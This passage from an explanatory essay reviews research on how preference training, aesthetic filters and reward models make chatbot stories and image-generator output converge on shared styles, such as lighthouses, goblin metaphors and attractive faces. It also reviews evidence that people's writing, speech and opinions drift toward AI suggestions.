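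Neither published novels nor amateur stories on Reddit explain the pattern. "Elias" is about 900 times as common in the models' stories as in a collection of contemporary novels. Hamilton and Mimno could also examine the training data of the Allen Institute's model, because the data for the Olmo 3 family are public. The 11 words were rare in the pretraining text, but 3,053 of the 78,958 stories in the post-training data contained at least one of them. The share rose from 3.0% of the stories in supervised fine-tuning to 8.0% in preference optimization and 10.9% in reinforcement learning.

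Mozo Quesada and colleagues describe this as tracing the pattern "end-to-end" to its source documents, which is more than Hamilton and Mimno claim. Hamilton and Mimno counted words in the data but did not remove the 3,053 stories and retrain the model to see whether the lighthouses disappeared. They also say that the words' frequency in the training data cannot explain how often the model uses them.

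The rising percentages do not show that judges liked lighthouses, because for pairs of preferred and rejected answers, Hamilton and Mimno counted only the preferred ones. If the rejected stories had just as many lighthouses, the judgements did not favour lighthouses. Even a real difference would be weak evidence about human taste, since most of Olmo 3's preference pairs did not come from human judgements.

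The small number of lighthouse stories may also be due to what users requested. About three-quarters of the 78,958 stories derive from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and many of the stories are fan fiction about anime, video games or cartoons. A request for a story about a particular cartoon character will rarely produce a lighthouse keeper. Requests as bare as "write a story" would be a fairer test, and the share among those could be much higher than 4%. Hamilton and Mimno found that the lighthouse stories were concentrated among generic fiction, but they did not calculate the share for bare requests.

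WildChat also records what some users wanted. Only 2.6% of the stories derived from it contained any of the 11 words, so users rarely asked for this kind of story, at least when they were specific. Several topics in the post-training data often featured crude humour or adult content. Hamilton and Mimno speculate that tuning teaches models to avoid such content and copyrighted characters, leaving gentle stories about lighthouse keepers. In that case, the company would have chosen what to exclude in order to avoid trouble, and the style would be an unintended side effect.

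Even a mild preference for inoffensive stories could produce a side effect of this kind if training ran to completion. Raising a theme from 4% of stories to 88% multiplies its odds by about 190. With β at 0.1, the optimal mix of stories shifts that much if the theme's reward is only about 0.52 higher than the alternatives', which corresponds to 63% of raters preferring it.

Earlier models are another likely source. "Elara" appeared 108 times per million words in the post-training stories but about once per million in the fiction used for pretraining. Language models probably wrote many of those post-training stories, since people did not suddenly start giving characters that name. Olmo 3 may then have learned to write about lighthouses from other companies' chatbots, which would also help explain why four developers' models share the habit. It is harder to find out whose taste the earlier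 chatbots had learned, because their training data are not public.

### Company rules and the goblins

Companies also set preferences in writing. Chalkidis found that all the developers in the survey define their aims as some version of helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness. They often leave unclear who chose these aims, and they rarely say which takes priority when two conflict. In Constitutional AI, a company writes down principles and a model applies them to produce training data, replacing many human judgements. The company's staff then decide what counts as a good answer, but anything the principles leave open, including most matters of style, depends on the model that applies them.

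OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains in unusual detail why the company's models began to fill their metaphors with goblins and gremlins. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. OpenAI traced the habit to an optional "Nerdy" personality, whose written instructions were to be a playful mentor and "undercut pretension through playful use of language". That personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's replies but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", about 78 times as many per reply as the rest of ChatGPT.

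The Nerdy personality instructions shown in the post do not mention goblins. OpenAI compared answers to the same training tasks with and without creature words. The reward meant to encourage the personality tended to score answers with the words higher in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked. As the words became more common during training in answers written under the Nerdy instructions, they rose by almost the same proportion in answers written without those instructions. Model-written answers containing the words also got into the supervised fine-tuning data. GPT-5.5, which never had the Nerdy personality, used the words more than GPT-5.4 did.

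This evidence is much better than the evidence for "delve" or the lighthouses, because OpenAI could inspect the reward and watch the habit grow. It also shows how several sources combine in one trait. The company wanted playfulness, and some users chose it, but the preference for goblins came from the reward signal and spread to people who had chosen neither playfulness nor goblins. Once OpenAI understood the cause, it retired the personality, removed the reward and filtered the data. Another developer could take much longer to notice a less comical habit.

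Replacing human raters with an AI judge does not make the result neutral, because the judge has also been through post-training. The replacement makes the origin of a style harder to trace.

### What raters agree on

Defenders of preference training can reply that it matters little who rates the answers, because people agree about much of what makes an answer good. The evidence partly supports them. Nearly everyone prefers a coherent answer to a garbled one. In Ali and colleagues' experiment, tuning on all the ratings reduced toxicity by far more than the difference in toxicity between models tuned on men's ratings and models tuned on women's. Reward models' scores also match average human ratings better across the full range of answers than among answers of similar quality.

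Some figures also exaggerate disagreement. Ali and colleagues report that raters disagreed roughly 85% of the time, but they count any difference on a five-point scale as disagreement. Three raters who all hesitate between a 3 and a 4 and choose at random will disagree 75% of the time, although they hold the same opinion.

People who agree on which answers are bad can still disagree about which good answer a model should give. A reader who wants spare prose and one who wants ornate prose can both reject a garbled story but prefer different well-written ones. Recruiting a wider range of raters would not satisfy both readers if developers still trained the model on a single score.

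## Do image generators converge on a house style too?

Companies reveal little about the raters who shaped their chatbots' prose, but several makers of image models have published the ratings they collected and the models they trained on those ratings. Developers can use people's preferences before training, by discarding pictures that a program predicts people will dislike. After training, they can tune the generator on people's choices between pictures, much as chatbot companies tune on choices between answers. Experiments show that this tuning can push pictures towards polish and conventional beauty, sometimes against the user's instructions. The evidence that different companies' generators share one style is weaker.

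### A beauty score for training images

The best-documented filter comes from LAION, a German nonprofit that publishes free training data. Its LAION-5B collection pairs more than five billion web images with captions. LAION's founder, a high school teacher, built a program that predicts how much people would like a picture on a scale from 1 to 10, and Schuhmann (2022), in *LAION-Aesthetics*, explains how it works. The program relies on CLIP, an OpenAI embedding model that gives similar lists of numbers to a picture and a caption that fits it. The predictor multiplies each number in a picture's list by a weight and adds up the results:

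score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

Training sets the weights and the constant b to match people's ratings. CLIP's numbers reflect what a picture shows as well as how it looks, so if raters liked photographs of mountains, pictures of mountains will score higher. Schuhmann also tried more complex models, some with slightly smaller errors, but chose this one because its top-ranked pictures looked best to him.

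Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, traced the ratings to three very different sources.

| Training set | Images | What they show | Average ratings per image | Who rated them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AVA | 255,530 | Photographs from an online contest site | 210 | Members of the site |
| Simulacra Aesthetic Captions | 146,372 | AI-generated pictures | 1.2 | 294 AI enthusiasts |
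| LAION-Logos | 26,730 | Logos from the web | 1.5 | 18 volunteers |

The raters were a narrow group. *Models All The Way Down*, Buschek and Thorp's online audit of LAION-5B, reports that the contest site's 50 most active reviewers account for more than 7.5 million reviews. Of the 41 who gave a location, 95% were in the United States, Canada or Europe, and most were middle-aged hobbyists from small American cities. Fifty people supplied 87.4% of the ratings for the AI-generated pictures.

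Buschek and Thorp conclude that a handful of AI enthusiasts and a 65-year-old engineer in Wisconsin had an outsized influence on what image generators produce. This is fair for the AI-generated pictures and the logos, since a typical image in those sets had only one rating. It is exaggerated for the photographs, because the predictor learned those scores from a community of hobby photographers, and one reviewer contributes less than half a percent of an average score.

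Schuhmann's predictor also treats the photographers' votes as ratings of the picture alone, although they were voting on entries in themed contests. Entries on themes such as fear tended to get lower scores, so the predictor may have learned to mark down disturbing pictures. The AVA paper reports that voters disagreed most about unconventional photographs, and averaging the votes hides that disagreement.

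LAION used the predictor to score 2.37 billion images with English captions. About 600 million, roughly a quarter, scored 5 or higher, and the developers of the first Stable Diffusion, a widely used open image generator, trained it on those. Buschek and Thorp report that Midjourney, a commercial generator, used the same subset, but Schuhmann names only Stable Diffusion. Developers now say less about their data, so nobody outside the companies knows how many current generators depend on this filter. The predictor remains easy to use. NVIDIA's documentation page *image.classifiers.aesthetic* lists it as the aesthetic classifier in a data-preparation toolkit.

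### Which art the filter would keep

Taylor and colleagues ran the predictor on 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York. Only 177 scored 6.5 or higher, a threshold researchers commonly use for "high-quality" images. These included 72 oil paintings and 60 Japanese woodblock prints, but no African, Islamic or ancient Egyptian art. In a second collection, of mostly modern Western art, 208 of 214 works by Édouard Cortès, a French painter of cityscapes, reached 6.5, compared with one of 762 works by Picasso.

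However, Stable Diffusion used a threshold of 5, which is much less selective. A filter at that level would pass most of Picasso's works, which have a median score of 5.51, but exclude more than half of abstract paintings, which have a median of 4.94.

At the museum, the median is 4.71 for the art of Africa, the ancient Americas and Oceania and 4.56 for Islamic art, but it is also only 4.72 for European sculpture and decorative arts and 4.82 for arms and armour. Much of the apparent preference for Western art may therefore be a preference for flat pictures over photographs of objects. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge this as a possible partial explanation.

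The audit measures which images the filter keeps. To measure how the filter affects the pictures Stable Diffusion generates, researchers would need a second model trained the same way on unfiltered images.

### Scorers trained on people's choices

In tuning, an image preference scorer plays the same role as a chatbot's reward model, but it rates a picture against a caption. Developers use its scores to tune generators, choose among finished pictures, filter training data and rank models, so the same scorer can be used both to train a model and to evaluate it.

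The instructions to raters differed by scorer, as Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) explain in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*. For PickScore, raters chose the picture they preferred from a pair. For the HPS series (Human Preference Score), they ranked pictures by a mix of personal appeal, quality and match with the caption. For ImageReward, they ranked pictures by match with the caption, fidelity and harmlessness.

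Most of these scorers are versions of CLIP or a similar model, trained further on the raters' choices. HPSv2.1, for example, scores a picture by the cosine similarity between the picture's embedding and the caption's. Before the further training, that similarity mainly measured how well the picture matched the caption. Afterwards, it also rises with qualities that raters tended to like, so a generator can raise its score by adding those qualities to every picture.

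Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) report in *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* that image generators tuned on scores from preference models such as HPSv2.1 repeat similar faces, styles, layouts and tones across different prompts. They call this "preference mode collapse". In one example, a prompt for a minimalist picture produced an oily, over-rendered one, which HPSv2.1 scored high and a person scored low.

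The newer HPSv3 used stricter criteria for raters and data. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), who argue in *Position* against tuning generators to one universal standard of beauty, note that about 89% of HPSv3's raters were between 18 and 40. To qualify, raters had to agree with professional artists 80% of the time, and the developers trained only on pairs where confidence in the raters' agreement exceeded 95%. This removes noise, but it also removes the pictures people disagree about, which are where unusual tastes would show up.

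### When the user asks for an ugly picture

Guo and colleagues tested what happens when a request conflicts with the usual standard of beauty. They had a language model rewrite 300 ordinary captions so that each asked for two to four qualities that a rating guide describes as bad, such as poor lighting or negative emotion. Ten generators made one picture from each original caption and one from each rewritten caption. The scorers then received both pictures with the rewritten caption and had to give the higher score to the picture that fitted the caption better. A separate model, whose judgements closely matched people's, determined the correct choice.

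CLIP, which has had no preference training, chose correctly 91% of the time. PickScore was correct 85% of the time, ImageReward 76%, HPSv2.1 about 56%, and HPSv3 38%, which is worse than chance. CLIP's score may overstate its ability, because the unconventional picture was the right answer in most pairs, and a scorer that favoured odd pictures would also have done well.

In a narrower test, Guo and colleagues generated happy faces and edited only the emotion, making them look angry, afraid or sad. When the caption specified anger, HPSv3 scored the angry face above the happy one only 19% of the time. For fear it scored the matching face higher 32% of the time, and for sadness 44%. BLIP, which had no preference training, did so 96%, 79% and 95% of the time, respectively.

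HPSv3 also gives low scores to famous art. Edvard Munch's *The Scream* gets 5.23, while polished AI-generated pictures often get 10 to 15. About 10,000 real paintings averaged 5.86, which would have placed them tenth of twelve in HPSv3's ranking of image generators.

Some of this bias reaches the generators. DanceFlux is a version of the open generator Flux tuned on HPSv2.1 and CLIP scores. In about 64% of cases, its picture for the unconventional request fit that request no better than its picture for the ordinary caption did. When Guo and colleagues asked for angry faces, DanceFlux's pictures scored 0.27 for anger, compared with 0.51 for the Flux version it started from. Its happy faces scored 0.61, compared with 0.50 for the original's.

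Tuning does not always have this effect. A version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 tuned on PickScore produced more conventional-looking pictures but did not follow the unusual requests significantly less often. Google's Nano Banana followed them very well, and Guo and colleagues report that OpenAI's GPT-Image does too. The leading commercial generators can apparently produce deliberately ugly pictures on request, so the failure comes from particular scorers and from developers who optimize heavily for their scores.

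A polished style is arguably a sensible default, since most people who type a short prompt probably want an attractive picture. Guo and colleagues accept that a system may favour common preferences when the user has not asked for anything else, but they object to overriding an explicit request. They also argue that users will gradually adapt to what the generator gives them, though they did not test this.

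### Attractive faces

Faces make the bias easier to measure. Mannering and colleagues asked 47 people to rank sets of four faces and told them that all were AI-generated, although half were real photographs. Among the real photographs, people tended to rank the faces they found more attractive higher, even when asked only about image quality. The tendency was stronger when they were asked for their aesthetic preference.

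The researchers tested whether scorers had the same bias by using software to change one facial attribute at a time in 100 photographs. They then measured how closely each scorer's output correlated with the size of the change. Of the 40 attributes, attractiveness had the strongest correlation with the score for PickScore, HPSv2.1, HPSv3 and a fourth scorer, MPS. The next table shows these correlations alongside the results for unconventional requests.

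| Scorer | Chose the picture that fitted an unconventional request (Guo and colleagues) | Correlation of score with attractiveness (Mannering and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| PickScore | 85.1% | 0.64 |
| ImageReward | 76.2% | 0.30 |
| MPS | 70.6% | 0.49 |
| HPSv2.1 | 56.5% | 0.68 |
| HPSv3 | 38.1% | 0.52 |

The scorers most prone to one bias were not the most prone to the other. PickScore handled unconventional requests best, but its link with attractiveness was among the strongest. HPSv3 handled those requests worst and had only a middling link with attractiveness. Generators tuned on different scorers could therefore end up with different styles. ImageReward's weak link with attractiveness may come from its instructions to annotators, which did not ask about personal taste, but other differences in how its developers collected and processed their data could also explain it.

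Mannering and colleagues then tested whether a scorer could override a request. An image generator turns random noise into a picture, so different noise gives a different picture. They asked the generator PixArt-α for "a photo of an unattractive face" and adjusted the noise in 20 steps to raise the HPSv2.1 score. The average predicted attractiveness of the faces rose from 0.15 to 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1. The scorer had the caption throughout, but more attractive faces still scored higher. Because the generator did not change, this is good evidence that the scorer caused the shift.

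Finished image generators show a similar bias, although its cause is less certain. For *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, Alvero, Dennison and colleagues (2026) asked image generators for pictures of people in ordinary jobs, without mentioning looks. American adults rated the faces from all 23 generators in the comparison as more attractive than photographs of real people. The photographs averaged 3.10 on a seven-point scale, and the generators averaged 0.34 to 2.06 points higher. The photographs came from research collections, so better lighting and styling in the generated images may explain part of the gap.

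The gap grew from 0.97 to 1.62 points between versions 6 and 8 of Midjourney, but shrank from 2.06 to 1.81 between two OpenAI models. New releases change the training data, filtering and tuning at once, and Alvero and colleagues say they cannot tell which caused these shifts.

This audit is better evidence of a shared bias than of lost variety, because a set of attractive faces can still be varied. Mannering and colleagues come closer to measuring variety. When they tuned two older generators on preference scores, the generated faces became noticeably younger and more female.

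### One style or several

Individual generators also tend to repeat certain images. *ACVA-Bench*, a test of how generators depict abstract ideas, found that GPT-Image-2 repeatedly used rings and hearts for marriage, and open arms or released birds for freedom (*ACVA-Bench*, 2026). Other models produced different images for the same words. The examples include only three pictures per idea, and many human illustrators would also draw rings for marriage.

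Midjourney's default images are harder to explain as human convention. When a prompt contains little that the model recognizes, it produces one of a small set of pictures. *An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) catalogues them. One, a woman with a bird on her head in place of a hat, appeared in response to several unrelated prompts. Adding a style to the prompt changed how the picture looked, but the woman and the bird remained.

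Some developers now compete by offering a different look. In *FLUX.1 Krea*, Black Forest Labs advertises an "opinionated" generator that avoids the oversaturated "AI look". This generator was also the best of the Flux models at following Guo and colleagues' unconventional requests, although its developers had tuned it on preferences too. They tuned it to their own team's taste instead of a general standard, and started from a version with less prior tuning, so either difference could explain the result.

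### Drift without a preference step

Pictures can also converge when nobody is tuning the models. In *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025) connected the image generator Stable Diffusion XL to LLaVA, a model that describes pictures. The generator drew a picture from a prompt, LLaVA described the picture in at most 50 words, and the description became the next prompt. The researchers started from 100 prompts chosen to be as different as possible and ran each for 100 rounds at seven temperature settings, for a total of 700 runs.

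One run began with a prime minister studying papers about a fragile peace deal. The scene turned into people reading in a library, then a grand library with no readers, and finally a luxurious red room. Across the runs, the final pictures, which Hintze and colleagues call "visual elevator music", fell into groups such as stormy lighthouses, gothic cathedrals, palatial interiors and cities at night.

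Both models stayed fixed, and no person or scorer chose between pictures, so preference training during the loop cannot have caused this convergence. A likely cause is the repeated loss of detail. A 50-word description leaves out most of a picture, and the generator fills the gaps with whatever usually accompanies the words that remain. If each round had a 5% chance of losing the original subject, the subject would survive 100 rounds less than 1% of the time. Hintze and colleagues compare the process to experiments in which people retell a story from memory, one after another, and the story drifts towards what the tellers expect.

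The claim that the runs arrived at just 12 motifs is less secure. The number comes from k-means clustering, which sorts any data into groups, with a rule of thumb to choose how many. Some of the 12 groups are broad, such as landscapes and animals in dramatic light. The main paper gives no matching count for the starting prompts, so how much the range shrank is hard to tell. The instruction to describe each picture in "vivid, artistic terms" may also have encouraged storms and cathedrals. In some longer runs, the pictures eventually switched from one stock scene to another, so the end points were not always permanent.

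A separate loop in *Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models* (2026) also settled within a few rounds. The similarity between successive pictures was generally above 0.75 from the second round on. This shows that each run became stable, but it doesn't show that different runs converged on similar pictures.

Hintze and colleagues repeated their experiment with every combination of four generators and four describers. The choice of describer explained 13.6% of the variation in how much the descriptions changed from round to round, and the choice of generator explained only 0.2%, so most of the variation came from neither.

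Earlier preferences may still have made the runs more likely to end with lighthouses and palaces. One of the four generators was Stable Diffusion 1.5, whose model family was trained on images selected by LAION's beauty filter, and another was playground-v2-aesthetic. The small effect of the generator suggests that aesthetic selection did little to change the speed of the drift, but it does not rule out an effect on where the drift ended.

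## Are people's own writing and tastes moving towards the models?

AI-assisted work can become more alike while people's unassisted work and preferences stay the same. For example, a student who borrows a chatbot's river metaphor in an essay may never write one unaided or come to like such metaphors. Experiments provide good evidence that AI-assisted work becomes more alike. The good evidence about unassisted language covers only a few dozen words, and most of the evidence about preferences concerns political opinions, which are only loosely related to taste.

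### Stories written with help

Doshi and Hauser (2024) began this line of research with *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*. They had 293 people each write an eight-sentence story for young readers. One group worked alone, a second could ask GPT-4 for one three-sentence story idea, and a third could ask for up to five such ideas. Another 600 people rated the stories before learning which writers could use AI.

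Stories from the third group scored 8.1% higher for novelty and 9.0% higher for usefulness (roughly, how publishable a story seemed) than those of people working alone. The gains went mainly to people who had done badly on an earlier creativity test, in which they named words as unrelated to each other as possible. People who had done well on the test wrote highly rated stories with or without GPT-4.

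Doshi and Hauser then compared each story's embedding with the average of the other stories in its group. On a scale from 0 to 100, access to one GPT-4 idea raised the similarity by 0.87 points, and access to up to five raised it by 0.72. The unaided stories' scores spanned 8.1 points, so the increase was about a tenth of that range. Someone who read two or three stories would probably not notice it. The assisted stories were also about 5% closer to GPT-4's ideas than the unaided stories, which suggests that the writers had anchored on the ideas they were offered.

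Doshi and Hauser compare the result to a social dilemma. Each writer does better by asking a model for an idea, but if they all ask, readers get a narrower set of stories.

Later experiments have mostly found similar results. De Rooij and Biskjaer (2026), in *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, combined 61 results from 19 studies of people working with AI and found a small but statistically significant increase in similarity. The conference version of the review, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), puts the average effect at 0.334 standard deviations. If the similarity scores follow a bell curve, a random score from the assisted work would be higher than one from the unassisted work about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if AI made no difference. The effect was larger when the task tightly limited the subject than when it left the subject almost entirely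 open. Publication bias, the tendency of journals to favour positive results, did not explain the effect.

### When a model rewrites the text

The largest figures come from *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025), since published in *Nature Human Behaviour*. Its abstract gives a total of more than 880,000 texts and a 21–50% reduction in the variance of writing complexity. These two numbers come from different parts of the research, so together they don't show that hundreds of thousands of people now write 21–50% more alike.

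The reduction comes from an experiment in which GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Gemini Pro rewrote 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 abstracts of computer science papers without human co-writers. All the originals were written before ChatGPT. The researchers then measured how much the complexity of the writing varied from text to text. For two of the instructions, to rephrase the text or to correct its grammar, the paper gives results for all twelve combinations of model, instruction and source. The variance fell by between 16% and 51% in eleven of them, and rose by 23% when Llama 3 corrected the grammar of the abstracts.

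The change also looks larger when measured by variance than by standard deviation. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so a 50% fall in variance is a 29% fall in standard deviation, and a 21% fall in variance is an 11% fall in standard deviation.

The rewritten texts kept their meaning but lost some signs of who wrote them. Sourati and colleagues trained programs to predict writers' traits from original texts, then tested them on the rewritten versions. The programs did worse on every trait, and their predictions of age were barely better than chance. They also classified more writers as Democrats and more as older. Some of the decline may reflect unfamiliar prose, since the programs were trained only on original texts. Programs trained on rewritten texts might recover some of the information that seems lost.

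These findings describe how models change a text. Someone who accepts every change may still write exactly as before the next day, and someone who rejects half of them will produce a more varied text than the experiment implies.

Most of the 880,000 texts belong to a second analysis, which followed Reddit stories, paper abstracts and local news articles month by month from 2018. The variance of writing complexity declined in all three after ChatGPT's release. It dropped abruptly in local news and gradually on Reddit. Among the abstracts, it had already been falling for years and then fell faster.

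The researchers also estimated the share of AI-written text each month and tested whether that share helped predict later changes in variance. It did for the abstracts and Reddit but not for local news. The Reddit result is fragile because the test used the previous 20 months to predict each month and had only 83 months of data. The collections also include AI-written text, so their variance could fall as the share of that text grows, even if no person's style has changed.

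### Indian and American writers

Autocomplete tools leave more of the decisions to the writer. For *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) recruited 60 people in India and 58 in the United States. Each person wrote in English about a favourite food, public figure, and festival or holiday, and wrote an email asking a boss for two weeks off. About half saw suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o as they typed.

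The average similarity between an Indian's text and an American's on the same topic rose from 0.48 without suggestions to 0.54 with them. This increase of 0.44 standard deviations was somewhat larger than the increase within either country. To find out which group was moving towards the other, the researchers compared writers who had suggestions with writers from the other country who did not. Suggestions brought Indians 0.22 standard deviations closer to unaided Americans, and Americans 0.12 closer to unaided Indians.

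Agarwal and colleagues attribute the difference to a Western bias in the model. The first food it suggested was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas. But the Indians also relied more on the suggestions, which made up 53% of their finished text and 42% of the Americans'. This could explain part of the difference, because people who use more of a model's words will move further towards it.

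The effect appears even in the email, which has no festivals or dishes that could reveal the writer's country. A program that guessed the country from the email was right 83% of the time when writers had no suggestions and 60% when they did. For emails written with suggestions, always guessing India would have been right 55% of the time, because more Indians than Americans had them. Grammar correction does not seem to explain the drop, since suggestions reduced errors by similar amounts in both countries.

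Some of the most quotable examples are weaker evidence. Three Indian participants who had AI suggestions named sushi as their favourite food, and none of those without suggestions did. Chance alone would put all three sushi lovers in the group with suggestions, which was larger, about 21% of the time. In a Diwali essay written without AI, the author described worshipping the goddess Laxmi and lighting earthen lamps, while an essay written with AI included the phrase "family gatherings and joyous celebrations". But the second essay was by a different person and still mentioned lamps and fireworks.

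Without suggestions, the Indians repeated words more than the Americans did. Suggestions removed this difference between the two countries by making the vocabulary in the Indians' essays more varied, although talk of flattening would suggest a loss of variety.

The average effect would be smaller in a population where only some people use the tool. If 40% of writers in each country used it, both writers would use it in 16% of Indian–American pairs, and exactly one would in 48%. Weighting the effects above by those shares gives an average of about 0.15 standard deviations, a third of the effect when everyone uses it. Years of daily use could raise that figure, while differences in the assistants and instructions people use could lower it. An experiment with one model and one short session can't show which matters more.

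### Chatbot words in the news

Other evidence comes from counting the words that models overuse. In *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, Juzek (2026) gave GPT-4.1 mini the first halves of up to 100,000 news sentences from 2020 and 2021 in each language and compared its endings with the real ones. In the English sample, the model used "emphasize" in 5,180 endings and the journalists used it in 16. Verbs with that meaning were among the overused words in 24 of the 34 languages.

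Juzek then took the 20 most overused words in each language and counted them in news from before and after ChatGPT's release. Between 2020–2021 and 2023–2024, these words became 15.1% more common on average, while comparison words that the model used about as often as people did became 4.5% rarer. The overused words became more common in 26 languages. They rose by 71% in German and 26% in English but fell by 33% in Persian and 30% in Japanese. With the top 50 words instead of the top 20, the average rise was 9.9%.

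The collection does not record which outlet published each sentence, and its mix of sources changes from year to year, which could explain some of the rises and falls. In ten languages with data back to 2012, some of the words were slowly becoming more common before ChatGPT and then rose faster. Juzek thinks AI may be amplifying existing fashions, but avoids a strong causal claim.

Even if chatbots caused the rise, nobody can tell from these data whether journalists changed their own vocabulary or let a chatbot write some of the sentences. Wider use of the words chatbots favour also doesn't prove homogenization. Juzek cites research by Fitterer and colleagues that found more chatbot-style vocabulary in English news but no clear evidence that articles had become more alike.

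### Words in conversation

Unscripted speech is a better test of what people have absorbed, because speakers can't paste in a chatbot's sentences. In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) transcribed English podcasts, and a later revision extends the data to April 2026. They trained a program to identify spontaneous speech by features such as hesitations, and kept 824,634 episodes.

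To estimate how often people would have said "delve" if ChatGPT had not existed, the researchers used a weighted mix of words that ChatGPT neither overuses nor underuses. They chose the mix so that its frequency over time matched that of "delve" before ChatGPT's release. Any gap between the two after the release is the estimated effect. The next table shows how that gap changed.

| Podcasts | Use of "delve" 13–18 months after ChatGPT's release, compared with the estimate | Use in the latest six months |
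|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | +44% | −15% |
| Education | +32% | −11% |
| Business | +31% | −30% |
| Sample from all categories | +9% | −35% |

The early rise was largest where people had probably read the most chatbot text. Sports podcasts showed a slight decline over the same period.

Yakura and colleagues ran the same analysis on the use of 3,535 words in science and technology podcasts. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common and 8 less common. Thirteen of the rises and two of the falls were statistically clear. At its peak, the typical word among the 36 was about 50% more common than expected. The researchers found no such rise when they repeated the analysis with each of 28 earlier months as ChatGPT's release date, so a long-running fashion is an unlikely explanation.

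This is the best evidence that chatbots have changed how people speak when they are not using one. It covers a few dozen words among people who make podcasts. The words that ChatGPT avoids did not become rarer, so speakers seem to have added some words without giving up others. Some speakers may have picked up "delve" from colleagues or articles rather than from a chatbot. The count would also include episodes in which the hosts laughed at the word.

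An experiment by Yakura and colleagues shows that people can pick up a word directly from a chatbot. In a picture-guessing game, 496 people played with a chatbot that consistently used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After the game and three minutes of unrelated tasks, the participants described new pictures aloud with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. Only 15 of them had noticed anything odd about the chatbot's vocabulary.

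People pick up words from one another in the same way and to a similar extent, but a chatbot reaches millions of people and a colleague only a few. The experiment measured the effect only minutes later, however, and it may fade within days. De Rooij and Biskjaer's review raises the possibility that similarity in creative work also persists after people stop using AI.

### Avoiding words that sound like AI

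The decline of "delve" is the best evidence against a steady drift towards the models. The word's use in podcasts peaked around the middle of 2024 and then fell below the level expected without ChatGPT. Yakura and colleagues think people began to avoid it once the press and social media had made it a sign of machine-written text. Words mark group membership, so a speaker who wants to sound authentic has a reason to drop one that sounds like a chatbot.

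The models changed as well. The decline in "delve" began at about the time GPT-4o became free to use, and GPT-5 has a much weaker preference for the word than earlier models had. Recent GPT models even remove it when they edit text, which leaves it rarer than in human writing. People who picked up "delve" from earlier models may therefore have dropped it because they were copying newer ones. The podcast data cannot distinguish this from deliberate avoidance, which would mean people were resisting the models' influence rather than still following it.

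People also have to recognize a chatbot word before they can avoid it. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" drew less attention and have stayed more common in the podcasts. Juzek cites similar findings for written language, where the best-known chatbot words declined after the public noticed them while others kept rising. People can probably keep a few notorious words out of their prose, but a habit that nobody has named, such as a preference for tidy endings, is harder to avoid.

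This kind of resistance can harm non-native speakers, who benefit most from a tool that makes their English more formal. Yakura and colleagues warn that words like "delve" could come to suggest low skill or careless use of AI. Someone who learned the word at school would face the same suspicion.

Writers also resist suggestions as they type. In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, people accepted only 12% of the suggestions they saw, though many of the others disappeared before anyone could have considered them. The researchers found no Indian participant who wrote about the first celebrity GPT-4o proposed. People with a firm preference kept it, and the model influenced how they described their choices more than what they chose.

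### Biased suggestions and opinions

Several experiments have tested whether writing with an AI assistant that favours one side changes what people think. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with an assistant set up to argue for one answer. Their posts leaned towards that answer, and so did the views they gave in a survey afterwards.

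*Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* reports the same pattern in two further experiments with a total of 2,582 people. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, the topics included standardized tests in education, the death penalty and voting rights for felons. Most participants were unaware of the influence. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that they had tried warning people before and after the task and that "nothing helped".

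*Reactive Writers* (2026), a study of how people engage with suggestions as they write, offers a possible explanation. A suggestion that arrives while a writer is still deciding what to say draws attention to one way of framing the subject. The writer then adds personal experience and a familiar tone until the suggestion feels like their own idea. The researchers note that their evidence is not strictly causal. If they are right, a warning would do little good, because by the end the writer is defending an argument they helped build.

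These experiments are good evidence that an assistant can shift opinions, at least for the length of a survey. They are less informative about ordinary chatbots, because the researchers biased the assistants on purpose. Naaman also worked on the autocomplete experiments by Jakesch and colleagues and by Agarwal and colleagues, so results from an independent laboratory would be valuable.

### Opinions are not tastes

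None of the experiments above measured whether people came to prefer a style after seeing a lot of it. The closest was the last part of the picture game, in which people chose the better of two labels for an object and picked the chatbot's word 63% of the time. That is a shift in preference, but between words like "mug" and "cup", which few people feel strongly about.

One reason to expect a larger shift is that people tend to like things more after repeated exposure. Juzek suggests that words that chatbots use especially often may become more acceptable in this way. But some participants in Juzek and Ward's experiment in India may have turned against "delve" because they associated it with ChatGPT. Repeated exposure could therefore lead readers to enjoy a style or tire of it, perhaps depending on whether they know where it comes from.

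Readers' approval of AI-assisted work does not show that their tastes have changed either. The people who rated Doshi and Hauser's stories found the assisted ones more enjoyable, but they were applying tastes they already had. The computational social scientist Sandra Matz says in CBS News' *AI could make people dull, one scientist fears. Here's why* that AI tends to "play it safe within a user's preferences" and so nudges people towards conventional choices. But someone who accepts a chatbot's safe restaurant recommendation may still prefer stranger food.

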